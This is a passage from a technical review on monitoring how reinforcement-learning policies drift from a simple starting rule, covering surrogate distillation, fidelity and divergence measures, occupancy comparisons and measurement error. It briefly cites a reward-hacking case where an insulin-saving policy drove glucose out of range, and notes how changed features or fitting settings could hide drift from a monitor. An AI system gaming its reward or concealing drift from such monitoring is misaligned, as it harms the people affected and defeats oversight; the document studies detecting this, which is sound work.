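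For verification, a translator turns each tree into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates how likely events are in a random process. At each leaf, the model usually takes the tree's action but sometimes a random one, depending on how often the network disagreed with that leaf on fresh data. PRISM then examines the drones two at a time, using 1,000 recorded runs to estimate how the others behave. Adding up the collision probabilities for all pairs gives an upper limit on the chance of any collision. The five-drone model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety.

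Farooq and Iqbal then ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes to see whether the results carried over.

| Event | Calculated from the trees | Measured on the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Safe separation throughout | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% |

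The safety figures agree closely, probably because only 7% of the disagreements between the trees and networks were in states where a drone was near another and might collide. Most of them, 68%, were in crowded regions where messages matter most. If the disagreements had been concentrated near collisions, the same fidelity could have given a very different result.

Fidelity alone would not have guaranteed anything about the network's collision rate. The network's collision probability can exceed the tree's by at most the number of steps times the disagreement rate. Here that is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. To guarantee the 1% collision limit with this bound, the trees would have to match the networks in about 99.997% of states.

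Farooq and Iqbal's calculation for a group of seven drones does not hold up. They put the error in each pair's collision probability at up to 0.08 percentage points and say that the total for the 21 pairs stays well below 1%. But 21 × 0.08 is 1.68 points, which is over the 1% limit before adding any collisions. The direct test on the networks is much stronger evidence than this calculation.

### Continuous actions and formulas

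Trees with one action per leaf suit a thermostat better than a robot arm, whose motors accept any value in a range. Such a tree can only approximate a smooth response with many small steps. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a small linear formula in each leaf. The tests at its branches can also combine several inputs, as in "0.7 × position + 0.3 × speed is below 0.5". A test like this draws a diagonal boundary, which an ordinary tree would have to approximate with a series of steps.

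ORCAID first groups the states the policy visits, so that common situations do not dominate, and samples new states around the centre of each group. It then grows the tree, removes inputs that hardly affect the fit, merges neighbouring regions that can share a formula, and repeats the process in a DAgger loop. For the car in the valley, it produced two rules that did as well as the original network.

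Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with three other methods on nine tasks, averaging over three trained policies and three surrogates for each. ORCAID generally matched the policy's actions more closely than ordinary trees did, usually with a much smaller model. Cubist, an older method that also uses linear formulas, was about as accurate but needed larger models. A smaller error did not always lead to a higher return, because small deviations can build up over an episode. For example, when one pole is balanced on another, even slight errors can topple them.

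*Symbolic regression* does away with the tree and searches for a single formula. This suits jobs where the starting rule is itself a formula, as when a trader hedges an option with Black-Scholes. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate formulas, scores them, and makes new ones by combining and randomly altering the best. The score typically has the form

accuracy − c × length

where c is the price of each extra symbol. Suppose one formula has 5 symbols and matches the policy 90% of the time, and another has 20 symbols and matches it 93% of the time. At 0.1 points per symbol the longer formula wins, by 91 to 89.5. At 0.5 points the shorter one wins, by 87.5 to 83. Same-size fidelity replaces this price with a hard limit, the length of the starting rule.

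*Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (Wang, Bulitko and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of finding such formulas for small networks that steered simulated creatures around a grid in search of grass. Besides using genetic search, the researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to read examples of a policy's choices and write a formula. They trained it on data from 450,100 randomly generated formulas. On 243 evolved networks, its formulas were more accurate on average than those from 45 minutes of genetic search, and its fastest setting took 0.63 seconds per network.

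Under one of the formulas, a creature goes left, up or right, whichever has the most grass, and goes down once its age exceeds all three grass readings. The formula matched the network on all but 3 of 512 random inputs, but the match might be better or worse in the situations the creature actually met. Wang and colleagues also took the 243 networks only from long-lived creatures that made the most energy-efficient choice at least 75% of the time, which probably made the networks easier to describe.

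*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to distilling a policy as it changes. Its system, DeRAN, manages a 5G mobile network. While a neural network keeps learning, DeRAN continually refits a readable policy to the neural network's recent decisions. The readable policy uses formulas to divide up capacity and if-then rules to move phones between cells. The readable versions earned 78% and 87% of the neural network's reward.

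Experts give DeRAN a fixed list of concepts to use in its rules, such as "target cell load". But DeRAN learns how to calculate each concept from raw measurements, using the same recent data. A rule about the target cell's load could therefore keep its wording while the meaning of "load" changed. A monitor that used learned concepts would have to freeze these calculations too, or it could miss drift.

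### Programs written by language models

A short program can hold a tree, a formula or a mixture of both. In *Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026), a language model receives a simple working program for a task, runs it, studies the results and revises the code. Across 27 control tasks, the starting programs averaged 0.204 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best model, Claude Opus 5, raised this to 0.728, compared with 0.656 for networks trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

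Zheng and colleagues keep a revision if it raises the task score, so despite the title, these programs do not imitate a trained policy. Using the method on checkpoints would require scoring each program by its agreement with the checkpoint and rejecting any that exceeded the size limit. Without the agreement score, the language model might write a good controller that bears no relation to the checkpoint.

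Zheng and colleagues distinguish revisions that change only a program's numbers from those that change its structure. Structural revisions succeeded slightly less often but usually brought larger gains. The two kinds of revision correspond to same-form and same-size fidelity, respectively. If the pattern holds for imitation, a search that stops early could underestimate same-size fidelity in particular.

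### Training the tree itself

Training a readable policy from the start avoids the gap between policy and surrogate. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called SYMPOL. Ordinary training adjusts a network by calculating how small changes to its weights affect its output, but a small change to a tree's threshold usually has no effect on the action. SYMPOL therefore uses strict yes-or-no tests to choose actions and a smooth approximation of them to calculate updates, so the policy is an ordinary decision tree throughout training.

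Marton and colleagues compared each method's reward at the end of training with the reward of the readable policy it produced. They measured the gap in standard deviations, where anything above 0.8 counts as large. The gap was 3.4 for distilled trees of depth 5, 2.5 for distilled trees of depth 8, and practically zero for SYMPOL. However, SYMPOL gets a lower return than an unrestricted network on some tasks.

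| Task | Network | Tree trained directly | Distilled tree, depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 500 | 500 | 476 |
| Car in a valley | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 |
| Moon landing | 241 | −57 | −150 |

The large losses from distillation depend partly on the size of the tree. On the pendulum task, Ringer and Tokic's tree of up to 1,024 leaves had a return of −207, compared with −174 for the network it was distilled from. The two studies used different networks, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that a small tree cannot reproduce everything the network does on this task.

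Marton and colleagues also give an example of what a directly trained tree can reveal. In a small grid world, a policy had to get past lava to reach a goal that was always in the same corner. It succeeded every time, but its tree showed that it had learned to follow the wall and avoid lava rather than to look for the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the policy got stuck. This fault was not visible from the policy's high return. A distilled tree might also have shown it, but only if the tree had copied that part of the policy correctly.

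When a policy is trained directly as a tree, same-size fidelity is 100% as long as the tree is no larger than the starting rule. SYMPOL's pruned trees averaged 50.5 nodes, including tests and leaves, so they would be larger than many starting rules. Rule agreement can still be measured, and reviewers can compare successive trees directly. But direct training replaces the network, so it does not help monitor an existing one.

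### When a surrogate is still readable

Only people can settle whether a surrogate is readable, but testing every surrogate on people would be slow and expensive. Kohler and colleagues instead use two proxies, program size and the time needed to compute one action. These work only after "unfolding", which translates every surrogate into plain Python that performs one operation at a time. Without unfolding, small and large surrogates of the same type had almost the same scores, because standard software libraries hide the difference.

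After unfolding, trees took less time per action than neural networks, which is consistent with earlier user studies that found trees easier to understand. However, a network's program could be smaller than that of a tree with a similar number of parameters. No type of surrogate was best on every task. The number of inputs best predicted how readable a good surrogate could be, and none of the surrogates reached the target score in the video game Seaquest, which has 180 inputs.

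Short programs can still be hard to follow. One of Kohler and colleagues' unfolded policies for the car in the valley calculates three weighted sums of position and speed and takes the action with the highest sum. It contains only nine numbers, but a reader has to do algebra to find out when the car accelerates to the left.

Ringer and Tokic count a tree's leaves to measure how readable it is, but they acknowledge that a larger tree with clear inputs may be easier to read than a smaller one with obscure inputs. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues count the numbers and conditions in a rule set, and they also asked six language models to grade the surrogates. The models preferred ORCAID's rules to ordinary trees on most tasks, but nobody has yet checked those grades against human readers. Wang and colleagues consider even a tree with five tests harder to read than a compact formula, but they did not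 test this on people either.

Same-size fidelity avoids the need for a general definition of "readable". If people have already read and approved the starting rule, a surrogate of the same size and type, with the same inputs, should be about as easy to read. The comparison is less reliable if the rule is a tree and the surrogate is a formula. It also fails if the surrogate uses elaborate features, since a single test on "distance to the nearest target" requires calculating the distance to every target. In those cases, it makes sense to write out both in the same language, including the feature calculations, before comparing their sizes.

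### What to keep fixed between checkpoints

In several of these studies, fidelity changed by many points while the policy stayed the same. Anyone monitoring a policy should therefore settle on one fitting procedure before looking at any results.

- **Features.** The hand-made features in Farooq and Iqbal's study added 19.7 points at the same tree depth. Someone who improves the features halfway through training could hide a large amount of drift.
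- **Size limit.** Raising the depth from 10 to 15 in that study added 6.7 points. The limit should come from the starting rule and should use the same measure of size throughout.
- **Sampling method.** This includes the number of states, the number of DAgger rounds, any weighting, and whether the states come from running the policy or from random inputs. The policy will visit different states as it changes, even under a fixed method.
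- **Fitting budget.** A longer search can find a better surrogate. With language models, the budget includes the exact model and the software around it. Zheng and colleagues kept the model GLM-5.3 fixed and changed only that software, and the average task score ranged from 0.466 to 0.722.
- **Choice of the final surrogate.** DAgger and genetic search both produce many candidates. VIPER keeps the best tree it finds in any round, and choosing by return can give a different tree from choosing by agreement.

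Computing time limits how often one can measure. For HalfCheetah, ORCAID took about 30 minutes per surrogate and an ordinary tree about 15 seconds. A hundred checkpoints would therefore take 50 hours with ORCAID and 25 minutes with ordinary trees, so it may make sense to fit ordinary trees throughout and use ORCAID only on checkpoints that look unusual. Each method needs its own baseline, computed at step zero.

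A fixed procedure can give a different tree when it runs on a fresh sample, so some movement in the score is measurement error. If a setting has to change, the old scores can't be compared with the new ones. Keeping every checkpoint, including the one from step zero, makes it possible to refit them all with the new setting.

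## Measuring the distance between policy and rule

There are several ways to calculate the distance between a checkpoint and a rule, even after the starting rule and the fitting procedure are fixed. For the same policy, one method can give a distance of almost zero while another gives nearly the maximum.

In the formulas below, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and π₀(a|s) is the same probability for the starting rule. A fitted surrogate can replace the rule in any of them.

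### Comparing actions

Action agreement is the share of states in which π and π₀ choose the same action. It is the simplest measure, and rule agreement and both fidelity measures are based on it. It does not measure how strongly the policy prefers its action. If the probability of heating falls from 95% to 55%, heating is still the most likely action and the agreement stays the same. A further fall to 45% changes the most likely action, although the policy has changed much less than in the first fall.

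*Total variation* uses the probabilities themselves. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, define it for one state as

TV(s) = ½ Σ_a |π(a|s) − π₀(a|s)|

and average it over states. If the rule always heats in some state and the policy heats 90% of the time, TV is 0.1. When both are deterministic, TV is 0 or 1 in each state, and its average is simply the share of states in which they disagree. Like VIPER's weights, total variation makes no distinction between a slightly different action and a very different one.

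*KL divergence* compares the ratio of the two probabilities:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ_a π(a|s) ln(π(a|s) / π₀(a|s))

Readable rules are usually deterministic, so they give every action but one a probability of zero. If the policy gives any other action even a one-in-a-million chance, the formula divides by zero and the result is infinite. The result is therefore the same for a policy that almost copies the rule as for one that ignores it.

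The usual way to keep KL finite is to smooth the rule, giving its chosen action a probability of 1 − ε and dividing ε among the others. With two actions and a policy that follows the rule 90% of the time, KL is 0.14 if ε is 0.01 and 0.60 if ε is 0.0001, so ε should stay fixed between checkpoints. Swapping the two policies also keeps KL finite, without smoothing, as long as the policy gives the rule's action some probability. KL(π₀‖π) is then −ln of that probability, or 0.11 here, but it doesn't reflect which other actions the policy takes.

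*Jensen-Shannon divergence* needs no smoothing. It compares both policies with their average, m = (π + π₀)/2:

JS = ½ KL(π‖m) + ½ KL(π₀‖m)

The average gives some probability to every action that either policy takes, so the result is always finite and at most ln 2, or about 0.69. In the same example it is 0.036. Like total variation, it does not measure how different the actions are.

For continuous actions, the natural measure is the mean squared error, the average of |π(s) − π₀(s)|² over states. It can hide rare, large departures. An error of 0.1 in every state and an error of 1 in 1% of states both give 0.01, so the largest errors are worth recording too.

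Total variation is of no use for deterministic continuous policies, as Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) explain in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. Two commands that differ by a millionth are different actions, which puts the distance at its maximum of 1. Adding random noise to both policies solves this. *SHIRO* (2022) uses bell-shaped noise, and if both policies have the same noise, with standard deviation σ, the KL divergence for a single command becomes

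KL = (π(s) − π₀(s))² / 2σ²

This divergence is the squared error in different units. For commands 0.2 apart, it is 0.5 when σ is 0.2 and 2 when σ is 0.1. If σ is the policy's own exploration noise, which often shrinks during training, the divergence will rise as σ shrinks, even if the commands stay the same.

### Choosing the states

Every measure so far is an average over states, so someone has to choose the states. They can come from running the rule, from running the policy, or from a fixed test set.

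Suppose a delivery robot makes trips of 100 steps and reaches a fork at step 10, where the rule turns left and the policy turns right. In every other state, the policy takes the same action as the rule. The policy and the rule agree in 99% of the states the policy visits and in 99% of the states the rule visits. Small changes to the example would make these two figures differ.

| Apart from turning right at the fork, the policy | Agreement on the rule's states | Agreement on the policy's states |
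|---|---|---|
| Acts as the rule would everywhere | 99% | 99% |
| Differs from the rule all along the right branch | 99% | 9% |
| Would differ all along the left branch, where it never goes | 9% | 99% |

The second policy is more worrying, and a monitor that sampled only states the rule visits would miss almost all of its differences from the rule. In the third case, the differences matter only if something puts the robot on the left branch.

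In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) used a fixed set of states for the task of driving a car out of a valley. They divided position and speed into 100 steps each and compared actions at all 10,000 combinations, whether or not the car would reach them. For tasks with too many inputs for a grid, they suggest using a set of recorded states instead.

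If agreement between the policy and the rule changes on a fixed set of states, the policy must have changed, because the states did not. However, a fixed set can miss what the policy does in states it has only recently begun to visit. Measuring agreement on the policy's current states as well covers this gap. If agreement falls only on the current states, the policy is probably reaching situations that the fixed set leaves out.

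### Comparing where the policies go

The main fact about the first robot is that it spends 90 of its 100 steps in states the rule never reaches. Agreement between the policy and the rule doesn't capture this, even when measured on the policy's own states, so one has to compare the states that each visits.

The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it as

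μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[Σ_t γᵗ · 1{s_t = s and a_t = a}]

The term 1{…} equals 1 when the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. For trips of fixed length without discounting, the occupancy measure is the share of steps spent on each state-action pair. Summing these shares over actions gives the share of steps spent in each state.

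Both robots spend 10% of their steps on the shared path. The rule spends the other 90% on the left branch and the policy spends it on the right, so the total variation between their state occupancies is ½ × (0.90 + 0.90) = 0.90, even though their agreement is 99%. Counting actions as well raises the distance to 0.91, because the two also act differently at the fork.

The average reward per step is the sum of each state-action pair's reward times its occupancy, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under any reward that depends on the state and action. If the robot's reward depends only on the state and lies between 0 and 1, the returns of the trained policy and the rule can differ by at most 100 × 0.90 = 90.

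*Chi-squared divergence* puts more weight on places the rule rarely visits. For state occupancies it is

χ²(μ_π‖μ₀) = Σ_s μ_π(s)² / μ₀(s) − 1

Like KL, it is infinite if the policy goes somewhere the rule never does, as at the fork. Smoothing the rule helps here too.

| Chance that the smoothed rule turns right | Total variation | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.891 | 4.1 | 89 |
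| 0.1% | 0.899 | 6.2 | 899 |

Laidlaw and colleagues penalise this divergence during training to prevent reward hacking. Their simulation of diabetes treatment is a realistic counterpart to the fork. A policy trained partly to save money on insulin usually gave only slightly less insulin than the original policy, so the two policies' actions were similar. But the small differences accumulated, and the patient's glucose was typically far outside the healthy range.

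Occupancies are hard to measure in practice. With several continuous inputs, a policy almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so counting visits doesn't work. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, and use its output to estimate the ratio between the occupancies. This estimate adds some error. A simpler but cruder option is to compare the distributions of a few important quantities, such as room temperature.

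### Differences without consequence

In the opposite case to the fork, the policy often differs from the rule, but the differences have no effect. Suppose the robot spends 80 of its 100 steps in a lift with its wheels locked. Throughout the ride, the rule sends the command "stop" and the policy sends "forward". They agree in only 20% of states, but the robot goes to the same places at the same times, so the distance between state occupancies is zero. Including actions would raise the distance to 0.80, so states alone are more informative for this purpose.

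Schaul and colleagues found similar rapid changes in networks learning Atari games by estimating the value of each action. After a single training update, the preferred action changed in roughly 10% of states. In Pong, it still changed in about 5% of states per update after the score had stopped improving. Most of the switches were between buttons with different effects, so not all of them can be assumed harmless. A training method that widened the gap in estimated value between the best and second-best actions reduced the switching.

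At that rate, a network's preferred action in a typical state would change about a million times over a full training run. The distances between successive checkpoints would therefore add up to a very large total even if the policy ended up close to where it began, so drift has to be measured by comparing each checkpoint directly with the original rule.

The plainest way to see whether differences matter is to measure the *loss of return*, J(π₀) − J(π), where J is the average return. It is zero for the robot in the lift. But an average can hide a great deal. If the policy gains 10 points from half of the starting states and loses 10 from the other half, the average loss is zero. Dahlin and colleagues avoid this by comparing returns from each starting state separately:

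gap = √( average of (V_π(s) − V_π₀(s))² )

V is the return from starting state s, and the gap in this example is 10. This gap is then divided by the largest absolute return to put tasks on a common scale.

Return and agreement can change independently. In Dahlin and colleagues' valley task, ordinary trees matched the network's actions more often as they got deeper, but the gap in returns rose slightly. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, a surrogate for Ms. Pac-Man played poorly although it matched its network in 82.9% of states, while a tree for Road Runner outscored its network despite matching it in only 54.7%. Loss of return can also mislead when the reward is wrong, because a harmful policy can then show a gain.

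### What a 1% disagreement can cost

The *performance difference lemma* connects differences in action to differences in return. It is usually credited to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). For an episode of T steps, it is

J(π) − J(π₀) = Σ_t E[A₀(s_t, a_t)]

The states and actions come from running the policy. A₀, the advantage measured against the rule, is how much the return changes if the robot takes action a_t once and then follows the rule for the remaining steps.

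In the proof in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, control passes from the rule to the policy one step at a time. The rule first controls the whole episode. The policy then takes over step 1, then steps 1 and 2, and so on until it controls the whole episode after T handovers. Each handover changes the return by one term of the sum.

If each step on the right branch gives a reward of −1 and every other step gives 0, the robot at the fork has one nonzero term, −90, while the robot in the lift has 80 disagreements, all with terms of zero. The lemma is exact, and it suggests a direct test where a simulator is available, in which we try both actions at each disagreement, let the rule finish both episodes, and compare the returns. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* also list versions of the lemma for two different environments, which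 would be needed if the simulator changed during training.

Without such a test, we can only give bounds. Suppose the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, and the policy's action differs from the rule's in a fraction ε of states.

- If ε comes from the rule's states, the earlier bound on a copy's extra cost, T²ε, applies. For 100 steps and a 1% disagreement, that is 100, the highest cost possible, so the bound is useless.
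- If ε comes from the policy's own states, the excess is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single departure can cost if the rule takes over afterwards. For 100 steps and 1%, this is simply u.

A 1% disagreement over 100 steps means one departure per episode on average. Its cost depends on whether the rule could recover from it. The cost is at most about 3 if the rule could get back on course within three steps, but it is 90 at the fork, where recovery is impossible. The first bound is therefore pessimistic, but not unreasonably so.

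How the disagreements are spread over episodes also matters. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use the chance that an episode contains any disagreement. If total reward always lies between 0 and R, the loss of return is at most R times that chance. For a policy that disagrees with the rule in 1% of steps, the bound is R if it disagrees once in every episode, but only 1% of R if it disagrees at every step of one episode in a hundred.

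This measure also removes the need to choose whose states to use, because it has the same value whichever of the two policies is run. The rule and the policy behave identically until their first disagreement, so they are equally likely to reach one. However, the measure soon approaches its maximum. If each step has an independent 1% chance of disagreement, 63% of 100-step episodes contain at least one. A harmless disagreement also counts as much as a disastrous one.

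The worst case may also be uncommon for policies trained by imitation. Foster and colleagues trained networks to imitate policies for a walking robot and an Atari game, and the share of possible reward lost did not grow with the length of the episode. This is less reassuring for a policy that is then trained on reward, because that training favours the departures from the rule that change the return.

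Continuous actions can make matters much worse. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in some control problems, the ratio of a smooth, deterministic copy's error in use to its error on the demonstrations grows exponentially with the length of the episode. This can happen even when the system would settle after a disturbance without any control. The copy never learns how the system reacts away from the demonstrations, and its corrections can make small errors grow. In one simulation, a controller that sent no commands started with larger errors than the learned copies but finished with smaller ones. The problem disappears if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. Otherwise, a small squared error on the rule's states is weak evidence that the policy will behave like the rule.

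### How much of the performance a simple rule explains

Two good policies will agree in many states because both are usually right. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) propose a measure that accounts for this. They studied networks that sort images and other data into two classes, and asked how much of a network's success a linear classifier could explain. A linear classifier adds up the inputs with fixed weights and compares the total with a threshold.

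Let Y be the correct answer, F the network's answer and L the simple classifier's. The mutual information I(F;Y) is the amount by which knowing F reduces uncertainty about Y. The conditional version, I(F;Y|L), is the reduction that F still provides to someone who already knows L. The part of the network's performance that the simple classifier explains is

μ_Y(F;L) = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L)

Suppose the two classes are equally common, and the network and the simple classifier are each right 80% of the time. Each then provides 0.28 bits of information about the answer, out of a possible 1. If they always give the same answer, the simple classifier explains 100% of the network's performance. If their mistakes are independent, they still agree in 68% of cases, but the simple classifier explains only 34% of the network's performance.

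Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks on four tasks, such as telling animals from objects in photographs. In the first epochs, a linear classifier explained almost all of the improvement. By the time the networks matched the linear classifier's performance, it explained 74% to 80% of the improvement. A random classifier that performed equally well explained between 2% and 52%. The result is therefore clear on most tasks but less striking on sorting handwritten digits, where the random classifier explained 52%.

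As training continued, the part explained by the linear classifier levelled off instead of shrinking. The networks kept what they shared with the classifier and added to it. A test with small networks in place of the linear classifier gave a similar pattern, though with less distinct phases.

For a policy, Y would be the best action in each state, L the starting rule's action and F the checkpoint's. If training corrects the rule's mistakes and keeps the rest, the explained part stays level while the policy's total performance rises. If the policy forgets things the rule got right, the explained part falls. Rule agreement drops in both cases, but tracking the explained part could separate useful drift from harmful drift. This requires knowing the best actions, which is realistic only for small problems or those with an exact solver.

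Nakkiran and colleagues also caution that a network can agree closely with a linear classifier without being linear. In one of their examples, the boundary between the two classes curved strongly in regions without training data. Likewise, a policy that looks simple on the tested states may not be simple on others.

Later research supports the general pattern, with qualifications. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) found an even simpler first stage, in which networks give the same answer to every input, based on how common each answer is. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, cites evidence that networks first learn the average of each class, then how inputs vary together, and only later more complex patterns. Language models similarly begin with the frequencies of single words and pairs of words.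 The paper also raises the possibility that networks learn the most frequent patterns first, which happen to be simple.

The order in which a network learns may depend on the training algorithm. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), ordinary gradient descent in a simplified two-layer network learns the components of a task one by one, strongest first. An idealised version of Muon, a newer algorithm, learns them all at the same speed. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) adds that researchers use several non-equivalent definitions of simplicity, so a network that learns simple things first by one definition need not learn short trees first.

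These studies mostly concern networks that learn from fixed data, whereas a policy's data change as it learns. The studies make it plausible that a policy trained from scratch passes close to a simple rule early in training, but this has to be measured in each case.

### Reading rule agreement and same-size fidelity together

The table applies both measures to the thermostat that started with the rule "heat below 19 degrees", using the same even spread of temperatures as before. The robot at the fork would also fall in the first row, so when a policy is classed as "near the rule", it is still necessary to check where the policy goes.

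| Rule agreement | Same-size fidelity | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still high | Still high | Near the rule | Heats below 19.2 degrees: 98% and 100% |
| Has fallen | Still high | Moved to another simple rule | Heats whenever electricity is cheap: 45% and 100% |
| Has fallen | Has fallen | No longer simple at this size, or the search missed a good surrogate | Threshold varies with price and hour: 80% and 87.5% |
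| Still high | Has fallen below rule agreement | A fitting error, because the starting rule is itself a candidate surrogate | None possible on the same states |

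## Telling a real change from measurement error

When fidelity drops between two checkpoints, the policy may have moved away from simple rules, or it may be just as rule-like as before and only the measurement has changed. At least six things can change the measurement this way.

| What moves the score | Check |
|---|---|
| Too few states | Calculate the standard error and add states if it is large |
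| Similar states within an episode | Resample whole episodes |
| A fitted tree that changes with the sample | Refit with several random seeds and average |
| Inputs missing from the surrogate | Distil the starting rule itself as a control |
| A change in the states visited | Score every checkpoint on one fixed set of states as well as on its own |
| A different surrogate size | Limit and record the number of tests, not just the depth |

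Rule agreement doesn't use a surrogate, so only the number of states, their similarity and changes in the states visited can distort it. All six problems can distort same-size fidelity. Even a depth limit can still allow error, because a tree of depth five can have from 5 to 31 tests.

### The precision of a single score

Farooq and Iqbal measured the 97.9% fidelity of their drone trees on 20,000 states that they had kept out of the fitting. If those states are independent, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

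√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.979 × 0.021 / 20,000) ≈ 0.001

or 0.1 percentage points. With 500 states it would be 0.64 points. Judged by this formula alone, a fall from 97.9% to 95.9% would be conclusive.

The spread reported across five random seeds is 1.2 points, about twelve times the standard error. If this is the standard deviation of a single fit, the difference between two independent fits has a standard deviation of 1.2 × √2, or 1.7 points, and a fall of two points or more would happen by chance about 12% of the time. A two-point fall is therefore weak evidence of a real change if it comes from one fit per checkpoint. Averaging ten fits per checkpoint reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.54 points, which makes the same fall hard to dismiss as chance.

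Farooq and Iqbal do not say whether the 1.2 points are a standard deviation, or whether they retrained the drones for each seed or only refitted the trees. If they retrained the drones, the spread would include real differences between policies. Anyone monitoring a policy should therefore measure the spread directly, by refitting the surrogate many times to one unchanged checkpoint.

Five runs can also be too few to show a real change. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an analysis by Agarwal and colleagues of a set of Atari games used to compare training algorithms. When they compared scores from five runs per game without allowing for uncertainty, a change that did nothing useful looked like an improvement in more than half of the comparisons.

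### Resampling whole episodes

Consecutive states in an episode are often nearly the same, so a tree that gets one wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. Farooq and Iqbal's 100,000 training examples came from 1,000 episodes, or 100 per episode. At that rate, 20,000 test states would come from only 200 episodes.

The usual correction multiplies the squared standard error by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

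where m is the number of states per episode and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same episode. With m at 100 and ρ at 0.1, the standard error rises from 0.1 to 0.33 points. If ρ is 1, so that the tree is right throughout an episode or wrong throughout it, the standard error is 1.0 point.

Resampling whole episodes gives the standard error without an estimate of ρ. One can draw 200 episodes at random from the 200 available, allowing repeats, and compute the fidelity on them. The standard deviation of the fidelity over a thousand such draws is the standard error. Drawing individual states would ignore the correlation and give 0.1 again. When two checkpoints are compared on the same recorded states, each draw should use the same episodes for both, so that the effect of episodes that are hard for any tree largely cancels out. Training and test states should also come from different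 episodes. Otherwise, the test set will contain near-copies of the training states, and the measured fidelity will be too high.

This procedure accounts for variation from the choice of test states but not from the instability of the fit, so it helps to know which is larger. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports a similar problem with robot arms, where even a single checkpoint scored differently when tested twice. The paper tests whether policies trained with different seeds could all share one success rate. For a policy called ACT, the seeds differed no more than chance allowed. For another, SmolVLA, four seeds succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 attempts, which was more variation than chance allowed. The same comparison works for surrogates. If refitted trees vary no more than resampling predicts, more test episodes will help, and if they vary more, averaging over more refits is better.

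### Distilling the starting rule as a control

In a *control distillation*, the fitting procedure is run on the checkpoint's states labelled with the starting rule's actions instead of the policy's. We know that a rule of the permitted size fits these labels exactly, so any score below 100% is due to the procedure.

Suppose the starting rule heats below 19 degrees by day and below 17 at night, but the surrogate's inputs don't include the hour. Between 17 and 19 degrees, no surrogate based on temperature alone can match the rule both by day and at night. If temperatures are spread evenly from 15 to 25 degrees and day and night are equally long, the best surrogate matches the rule in 90% of states. In a cold spell that keeps the room between 16 and 20 degrees, it matches in only 75% of states.

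A policy that still followed the rule exactly would therefore appear to lose 15 points of fidelity. The control would lose the same 15 points, while rule agreement would stay at 100%. If fidelity were measured on a fixed set of states, neither fidelity score would change.

If the policy's score fell to 65% instead, the control would account for 15 of the 25 points lost. This subtraction is only approximate, because the policy may depend on the missing input more or less than the rule does. The control also does not help detect an input that the policy has started to use but the rule never needed, because omitting that input lowers only the policy's score. Adding the input and refitting the saved checkpoints would show whether the policy is still simple.

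### Why comparing tree diagrams misleads

The printed trees for two checkpoints can differ even when the policy hasn't changed. CART chooses each test by comparing scores, and when two inputs separate the actions almost equally well, a slightly different sample can change which one it picks. If this happens near the top of the tree, every test below it sorts different groups of states, so the whole diagram can change.

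Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, repeatedly fitted trees to one unchanged random forest, a model that combines the answers of many trees. The fitted trees agreed with the forest about 95% of the time whether each test could use up to 10,000 or up to a million generated examples. However, all 100 repetitions produced the same structure only when the limit was a million.

In *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) ran a similar experiment with three types of surrogate and two medical datasets. They counted two trees as having the same structure if they tested the same inputs in the same places, even if the thresholds differed. The table gives the share of 100 repetitions in which the most common structure appeared.

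| Surrogate | Breast cancer, 1,000 examples | Breast cancer, up to 100,000 | Mammography, 1,000 examples | Mammography, up to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of depth 3 | 11% | 94% | 44% | 100% |
| Rule list | 33% | 100% | 21% | 94% |
| Formula | 48% | 95% | 66% | 83% |

The breast cancer trees were probably so unstable because they relied on the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, which are nearly interchangeable.

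The number of examples needed to choose reliably between two surrogates is roughly

n > 2Z²σ² / d²

where d is the difference between their average errors, σ is the standard deviation of that difference from one example to the next, and Z is 1.645 for a 5% risk of the opposite choice on a new sample. Suppose one tree matches the policy in 97.9% of states and another in 97.7%, and exactly one of them is right in 2% of states. Then d is 0.002, σ² is about 0.02, and n is about 27,000 independent states. If the trees were ten times closer in fidelity, it would take a hundred times as many.

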